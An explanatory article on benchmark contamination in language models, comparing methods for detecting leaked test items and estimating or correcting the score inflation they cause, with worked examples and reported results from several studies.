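Outsiders usually have only a real model's score, which many combinations of leaked share, number of copies and clean score could produce. If a model recalls every leaked answer and scores 76%, its clean score could be 76% with no leak, 70% with a fifth of the test leaked, or 60% with two fifths leaked. It could also be 60% with only a fifth leaked, if training on the leaked questions raised the model's accuracy on the others to 70%.

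To narrow this down, evaluators can search the training data, study how the model responds to the questions, or run experiments on similar models.

### Searching the training data

If the training data is available, evaluators can look for the test items in it and compare the model's results on the items they find with its results on the rest. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, measure the effect with the estimated performance gain:

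EPG = (score on the whole benchmark) − (score on the items marked clean).

A model that recalls 200 leaked answers on a 1,000-question test and gets 60% of the rest right scores 68%, so the EPG is 8 points. If the leak didn't help with the other questions, it inflated the score by exactly those 8 points.

The difficult part is deciding which items to mark as contaminated. Singh and colleagues compared four methods. The one with the best overall results finds the longest run of at least eight tokens that an item shares with the training data, divides the run's length by the item's length, and marks the item if the result is above a threshold.

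The threshold can change both the reported share and the estimated gain. Suppose a strict threshold flags only 100 of the 200 leaked questions. The reported share falls to 10%, and the 100 leaked questions it misses raise the score on the "clean" items to 64.4%, so the EPG is only 3.6 points. A loose threshold might flag all 200 but also 300 clean questions. If those 300 were a random sample of the clean questions, the reported share would rise to 50% and the EPG would stay at 8 points.

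However, false matches are not random. Maths word problems share stock phrases with unrelated text, and one false match was "a mosaic with chips of". On GSM8K, the arithmetic benchmark, the EPG of the 65-billion-parameter Llama 1 model rose when the researchers moved weakly matching items back to the clean group. This can only happen if the model did worse on those items than on the rest of the clean group. Perhaps longer problems are both harder and more likely to contain a matching phrase.

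Singh and colleagues therefore choose a separate threshold for each model and benchmark, the one that gives the largest value of

z = EPG / (σ/√N),

where N is the number of clean items and σ is the standard deviation of the model's results on the whole benchmark. For a model that scores 70%, an EPG of 5 points gives a z of 2.2 with 400 clean items but only 1.1 with 100. The rule avoids thresholds that leave too few clean items for a reliable comparison. But picking the largest of many values also favours thresholds that look good by chance, so the chosen gain will tend to be too high. Choosing the threshold on half of the items and measuring the gain on the other half would remove this bias.

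The study covered 13 benchmarks and seven models from the Llama 1 and Pythia families. For the largest Llama model, the EPG was about 25 points on Big Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and 18 on HumanEval. It was at least 10 on HellaSwag, MMLU and PIQA. The gains for the largest Pythia models were mostly between 2 and 8 points.

The search marked more than half of the items as contaminated on eight of the 13 benchmarks in Llama's training data. This definition of contamination is much broader than the one in most leak experiments. The best threshold for the largest Llama model on GSM8K was 0.11, so a problem of 100 tokens counts as contaminated if 12 tokens in a row appear anywhere in the training data. On two other benchmarks, COPA and SIQA, the search marked up to about half of the items as contaminated, but the researchers found no significant gain for any model.

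EPG also assumes that the marked and clean items would have been equally hard without the leak. Easy or famous questions may appear on more websites, and the model's better results on them would then look like contamination. If the leak also improves results on unseen items, EPG understates the inflation. In Chai and colleagues' TruthfulQA experiment, Mistral's results with a 20% leak imply about 61 points of inflation but an EPG of only about 2, because the leak helped almost as much with the questions that weren't leaked.

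### Detecting a leak without the training data

Few developers publish their training data, so many detection methods use only the model. In *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that fine-tuning changes a model's internal representation of new text more than its representation of familiar text. They take a vector for each benchmark item from the model's last layer, fine-tune the model on the benchmark for one epoch, and calculate the vectors again.

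Let u_ij be the squared distance between the vectors for items i and j before fine-tuning, and v_ij the distance afterwards. In its simplest form, the kernel divergence score is

KDS = −(1/E) · Σ e^(−u_ij) · |v_ij − u_ij|,

where the sum is over all pairs and E is the square root of the sum of e^(−u_ij). The exponential gives more weight to pairs that were close together at the start. If the distance between two items goes from 0.5 to 0.9, the pair adds 0.24 to the sum. If it goes from 0.5 to 0.55, the pair adds only 0.03. The minus sign makes the score higher for a more contaminated benchmark.

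Choi and colleagues require such a score to be monotonic, meaning that it rises with the share of seen items, and consistent, meaning that different samples with the same share get about the same score. They tested for both properties by mixing texts that a Mistral model had and hadn't seen. They varied the seen share from 0% to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points and drew five random samples at each share.

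The rank correlation between the score and the true share of leaked data averaged 0.990 over three datasets, where 1 means a perfect ordering. In the dataset with plotted scores, samples with the same share had similar scores. Some simpler methods did almost as well. Average perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a text, had a correlation of 0.966. But a method based on file compression ordered the shares exactly backwards on a set of book excerpts.

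A known weakness of the three datasets is that differences in date can help to tell seen texts from unseen ones. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test on six parts of the Pile, a public training corpus with separate training and validation sets. The correlation averaged 0.944, so dates were probably not the main reason for the good results.

A detector's score should change a lot as the share of leaked benchmark data rises from 20% to 100%, while the score on a contamination-resistant benchmark should hardly change. A large standard deviation across contamination levels is therefore good in a detector, provided that its score moves in the right direction and varies little between samples at the same level.

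The kernel divergence score is relative and doesn't give the share of leaked data. It is meant to rank benchmarks by how contaminated they are for a given model, but the tests vary the share within one dataset at a time. Two benchmarks with the same share could still get different scores because their questions differ in length or subject. To turn the score into a percentage, an evaluator would need items from the same benchmark that were definitely in the model's training data and others that definitely weren't. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

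### Preparing a benchmark so that leaks are detectable

Before they publish, benchmark makers can make contamination easier to detect. In *STAMP Your Content*, Rastogi, Maini and Pruthi (2025) have a language model reword each item several times, each time with a different watermark. The watermark uses a secret key and the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two lists, and makes words from one list slightly more likely. The benchmark maker publishes one version of each item and keeps the others private.

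A model that hasn't trained on the public versions should have no general preference for them. For each item, the test calculates

d = (perplexity of the public version) − (average perplexity of the private versions).

A paired t-test then checks whether the average d is below zero, which would mean that the public wording is more familiar to the model.

Rastogi and colleagues added one copy of each of four reworded benchmarks to 6.7 billion tokens of text and continued training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the mix. Each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the data. The method detected all four, with p-values between 0.000007 and 0.0007. It gave no false positives for the original model, or for the contaminated model when tested on other items from the same benchmarks, reworded with the same keys.

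A significant result shows that the model trained on at least some of the benchmark, but not how much the score rose. A test that combines small differences over many items can detect a single copy, even though one may hardly change the score. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, and it doesn't work for benchmarks that are already public in their ordinary form.

Some models write out test details that they could hardly have learned elsewhere. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* looks for this in Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents that checks their work with hidden tests. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach and doesn't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers prompted Kimi K3.1 Pro to list its instructions, the list included all four ranges the hidden test checks. Vocal ranges are fairly standard in choral music, so this example alone is weak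 evidence. But an automatic judge found what appeared to be rules from the hidden tests in the model's work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi K3.

### Why removing suspicious items doesn't fix the score

An obvious correction is to remove the items that a detector flags and score the model on the rest. How well this works depends on three numbers. Let α be the leaked share, t the fraction of leaked items that the detector catches, and f the fraction of clean items that it flags by mistake. Of all the items, α(1 − t) are leaked and remain, and (1 − α)(1 − f) are clean and remain. The leaked share of the filtered test is therefore

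α(1 − t) / [α(1 − t) + (1 − α)(1 − f)].

The table assumes a fairly good detector (t = 0.7, f = 0.1), a 1,000-question test, and a model that recalls every leaked answer and gets 60% of the others right.

| Leaked share before | Questions left | Leaked share after | Inflation before | Inflation after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 780 | 8% | 8 points | 3 points |
| 50% | 600 | 25% | 20 points | 10 points |
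| 80% | 420 | 57% | 32 points | 23 points |

The filter divides the ratio of leaked to clean questions by three in every row. If the ratio starts at one to four, about 8% of the remaining questions are leaked, compared with about 57% if it starts at four to one. To reduce the leaked share from 80% to 5% with the same false-alarm rate, the detector would have to catch almost 99% of the leaked questions.

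Real detectors can be much worse than the one in the table. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment, five methods that judge items one at a time did no better than guessing. For such a detector, t equals f, so filtering leaves the leaked share unchanged.

Chai and colleagues also object that a filtered test is no longer the same benchmark, so its scores aren't comparable with earlier ones. Filtering may also introduce selection bias, because many detectors flag items that the model predicts unusually well, and some of those will be easy questions that weren't in its training data. Removing them makes the remaining test harder and could lower the score of an uncontaminated model.

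Their alternative keeps every question but changes how the model processes it. They train a small network to slightly change the numbers that represent the question inside the model. The training pushes the contaminated model's answers towards those of a less contaminated reference model, usually the same model before fine-tuning.

The correction worked very well in some cases but left a large error in others. It lowered Mistral's accuracy on leaked MMLU questions from 89.2% to 45.8%, almost the same as the clean control's 45.1%. On leaked TruthfulQA questions, it lowered accuracy from 97.6% to 53.3%, but the clean control scored only 28.7%.

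The result also depends on the limit set on how much the method can change. For Llama 3 on TruthfulQA, the remaining error was 51 points at the smallest limit and 2 at the largest. On MMLU, the largest limit also lowered the model's score on an unrelated clean test by 10 points. Chai and colleagues could compare the limits against a clean control, but without one, an evaluator of a real model wouldn't know which corrected score to believe.

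Fine-tuning may also have made the model better at the task, and training it to imitate an earlier version could remove that improvement along with the memorised answers. If the benchmark leaked during pretraining, the earlier version would be contaminated too. Mild contamination of this reference model seems to matter little, since results stayed fairly stable when it had seen up to 30% of the test items.

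### An experiment with answers that no model can work out

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) measures the effect of a leak without having to estimate how a clean model would score. Each of its 2,048 new programming tasks has a code and four options, and a private list determines which option is right for that code. For example, a task might ask for all records with a value of at least X, where X could be 3, 5, 7 or 9. Nothing in the task shows which number goes with its code, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess.

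The experiment tests Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 31B on writing SQL database queries and short Python programs. For each model and kind of task, Singh trained two LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. One was trained on the answers to half of the tasks and the other on the answers to the rest. The effect is the average accuracy on each task with the adapter trained on its answer, minus the accuracy with the other adapter. Each task is therefore its own control, and both models in each comparison have had the same amount of training.

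| Model and task | Answer not seen | Answer seen | Effect | Adapter scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 points | 0.31 |
| Mistral, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 points | 0.41 |
| Gemma, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 points | 0.44 |
| Gemma, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 points | 0.28 |

All four effects are statistically significant but small, considering that each answer appeared 64 times in training, 32 times in each of two formats. Part of the reason may be the adapter scale, which presumably sets how strongly the added weights affect the model. For each model, the larger effect comes with the larger scale. The effect sizes therefore depend as much on the chosen settings as on contamination, and they can't be used to correct other models' scores.

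The effect remained when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) or changed the names of tables and fields (2.8 to 5.6 points). But the code the model has to remember stays the same in every version, so this is an easier test of transfer than a reworded maths problem, which has no such label.

The experiment provides good evidence that leaked information can raise a score, but it does so by removing much of what makes real benchmark scores hard to correct. An uncontaminated model can answer many ordinary benchmark questions by reasoning, and training on some of them can help with others. Neither was possible in this experiment, and accuracy on the unseen tasks stayed at the 25% expected from guessing. Singh therefore describes the result as the effect of one controlled form of exposure after pretraining, not as an estimate of natural contamination.

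### Auditing a model with new wording

Opoku and Banahene developed *CleanScore*, an audit for evaluators who can only ask a model questions and mark its answers. It compares the model's accuracy on a benchmark's public wording with its accuracy on two reworded versions of each question. Rewording can change the difficulty, so Opoku and Banahene also write entirely new questions, reword them in the same way, and measure the gap on these. No model can have trained on the new questions, so this gap estimates the effect of rewording alone.

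The method assumes that this ordinary effect differs between the benchmark and the new questions by no more than ρ, which the researchers set mainly at 2 points. If the gap on the benchmark is between L and U, and the gap on the new questions is between l and u, the part due to earlier exposure is between

L − u − ρ and U − l + ρ.

Suppose the benchmark gap is between 4 and 12 points and the gap on the new questions is between −3 and 5. Exposure then accounts for between −1 and 15 points. The benchmark gap is clearly above zero, but the audit can't rule out that rewording caused all of it.

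Opoku and Banahene audited five open models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 200 questions each from GSM8K and ARC-Challenge. The gaps ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and no model met their standard for a benefit from the public wording. This is weak evidence that the models didn't benefit. In simulations with a true 10-point advantage, the audit reported it only 5% of the time on GSM8K and 11% on ARC, mainly because it used just 60 new questions for GSM8K and 40 for ARC. The researchers have designed a larger audit with 800 GSM8K questions and 900 new ones, but they haven't run it.

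The limit on answer length affected the scores much more than anything the audit measured. The researchers first limited answers to 320 tokens, which cut off 30% of Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K answers. When they raised the limit to 768, the model's score on the public questions rose from 71% to 93%, while the gap between its scores on the public and reworded questions stayed close to zero.

The small gaps don't show that the models were clean either, since much of the gain from the researchers' deliberate GSM8K leak carried over to new wording. The results for the four contaminated models, each trained four times, show why an evaluator can't correct for this by multiplying the visible gap by a fixed number.

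| Model | Gain on leaked wording | Gain on new wording | Visible gap | Multiplier needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 24.3 | 15.4 | 8.9 | 2.7 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 12.5 | 4.0 | 8.5 | 1.5 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 46.0 | 36.1 | 9.9 | 4.6 |
| StableLM-2-1.6B | 18.0 | 21.3 | −3.3 | none |

The first three models have almost the same visible gap, but their real gains range from 12.5 to 46 points. For StableLM, the gap has the wrong sign, so no positive multiplier could correct it.

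### The leak that lowered the score

One of *CleanScore*'s experiments failed. The researchers leaked 100 ARC questions to StableLM, each with its list of options and a final line such as "Answer: A." Accuracy on those questions fell from 46% to 28%, while accuracy on 100 questions that hadn't leaked rose by 4 points, which puts the effect of the leak at −22 points. The researchers had decided beforehand to count the experiment only if the effect was at least +5 points, so they drew no conclusion from it about how leaks transfer to new wording.

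The leaked format didn't match the scoring method. The scoring software checks which option's text the model gives the highest probability as a continuation of the question, without ever showing the model a list of options. Training had apparently made the model favour whichever option came first in the original list. It chose that option for 68% of the leaked questions and 19% of unseen questions. The training loss fell from 1.01 to 0.16, so nothing in the training run looked wrong.

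The researchers then repeated the experiment, this time leaking each question with the text of the right answer instead of the list and the letter. Accuracy on the leaked questions rose from 46% to 100%, and the estimated effect went from −22 to +49 points. The researchers acknowledge that the plan for the failed experiment had ruled out any more ARC studies. They continued because they thought the fault lay in the set-up, and the size of the change supports this.

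The audit would have missed the successful leak completely. Its ARC rewrites change the question but keep the answer options, and the gain on them was 51 points, slightly more than on the leaked wording. When the researchers also reworded the options, the gain averaged 20 points over four training runs. A control run without a leak gave effects within 2 points of zero, so fine-tuning alone didn't produce these gains.

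The two leaks had the same share and number of copies and were tested on the same model, but their effects differed by 71 points because the answers were written differently. An evaluator who knew the exact share and number of copies for a real model could therefore misjudge even the direction of the effect.

### Counting leaked answers as wrong

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses the test items that a pretrained model writes out to adjust its score directly. In a normal evaluation, the model's own answers to those items count as wrong, and the total number of items stays the same. The result is called the Anti-Hack score:

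Anti-Hack score = (right answers to items that the model did not write out) / (all items).

The paper applies this to four models on 20 benchmarks. The average score of Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base falls from 85.2 to 68.6, which moves it from first place to last. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Base loses 5.0 points, and the DeepSeek and Tencent models lose 1.5 and 1.3.

This correction assumes that the model would have got every leaked item wrong without the leak, which is very unlikely for a strong model and an easy test. The published figures can also be used to calculate the model's accuracy on only the items it did not write out. The table compares the two results for ERNIE.

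| Benchmark | Reported score | Share written out | Anti-Hack score | Accuracy on other items | EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 100.0% | 96.3% | 3.7% | 100.0% | 0.0 |
| OpenBookQA | 98.6% | 85.4% | 14.2% | 97.3% | 1.3 |
| GSM8K | 91.2% | 80.1% | 17.2% | 86.5% | 4.7 |
| GPQA-Main | 59.2% | 34.6% | 32.8% | 50.2% | 9.0 |
| MMLU | 86.9% | 6.9% | 80.6% | 86.5% | 0.4 |

On GSM8K, the Anti-Hack score removes 74 points, while the EPG suggests about 5 points of inflation. Applying the EPG correction to all 20 benchmarks lowers ERNIE's average by about one point and leaves it in first place. Its rank therefore depends on what the evaluator assumes about the leaked items.

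The EPG is probably too low here. A model that can write out 80% of a test has very likely trained on the rest as well, so the "other items" may not be clean. HumanEval also has only six of these items. The clearest sign of inflation is on GPQA-Main, a set of graduate-level science questions, where ERNIE correctly answered 76% of the questions it had written out and 50% of the others. That gap is far too large to be chance, although the questions it memorised could also have been easier.

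The Anti-Hack score may also be too high if the model memorized many leaked items that it didn't write out, because the method doesn't adjust for those items.

The matching rule also affects the adjustment. The main results count an item as a match only if the model reproduces the question, any options and the answer. If reproducing the question alone counts, ERNIE's average falls to 60.9 instead of 68.6. Some matches aren't leaks. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two, so a model that sees one can often write the other. All four models matched between 12.6% and 14.4% of its items. The paper warns that these matches are not evidence of leakage but still subtracts them, which accounts for about a third of the loss for the DeepSeek and Tencent models.

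The Anti-Hack score works better as a warning than as an estimate of ability. A large drop shows that most of a model's score comes from items it can recite, which is a reason to test the model on new questions. The drop doesn't show how many of those items the model could have solved.

### Can a laboratory curve correct a real score?

Even with an estimate of the leaked share, subtracting the inflation shown by a curve like Zhao and colleagues' would make a model's score look more exact without making it more accurate. At an 80% share, their average gains ranged from 12 to 41 points depending on the task, and none of the tasks resembles GSM8K. The number of copies and the later training would also have to match the study's, and nobody outside Baidu is likely to know either for ERNIE.

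Testing a model on new questions of the same kind avoids most of these unknowns. Opoku and Banahene describe *GSM1k*, a set of new arithmetic problems whose makers matched them to GSM8K in style and difficulty. Accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems for some families of models and about the same for others. This comparison also detects inflation that remains after questions are reworded, because the new problems have different answers. But it depends on the two sets being equally hard, and practice that helps with all problems of this type will raise both scores.

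Developers could produce a better curve for their own models. Before training, they could write new questions in the style of a benchmark. They could then plant groups of these questions in the training data at different doses and hold one group out, as Bordt and colleagues did. A thousand questions of 100 tokens each, copied 50 times on average, would add 5 million tokens, a negligible share of a training run of trillions.

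The curve would then come from the right model, with the right amount of later training. The developers could search their own data for copies of the real benchmark and read the gain for that number of copies off the curve. They would have to plant the questions at the same stage of training and in the same format as the real leak, since *CleanScore*'s failed experiment shows how much the format can matter. They still could not measure gains from practice, because these would raise the held-out score too.
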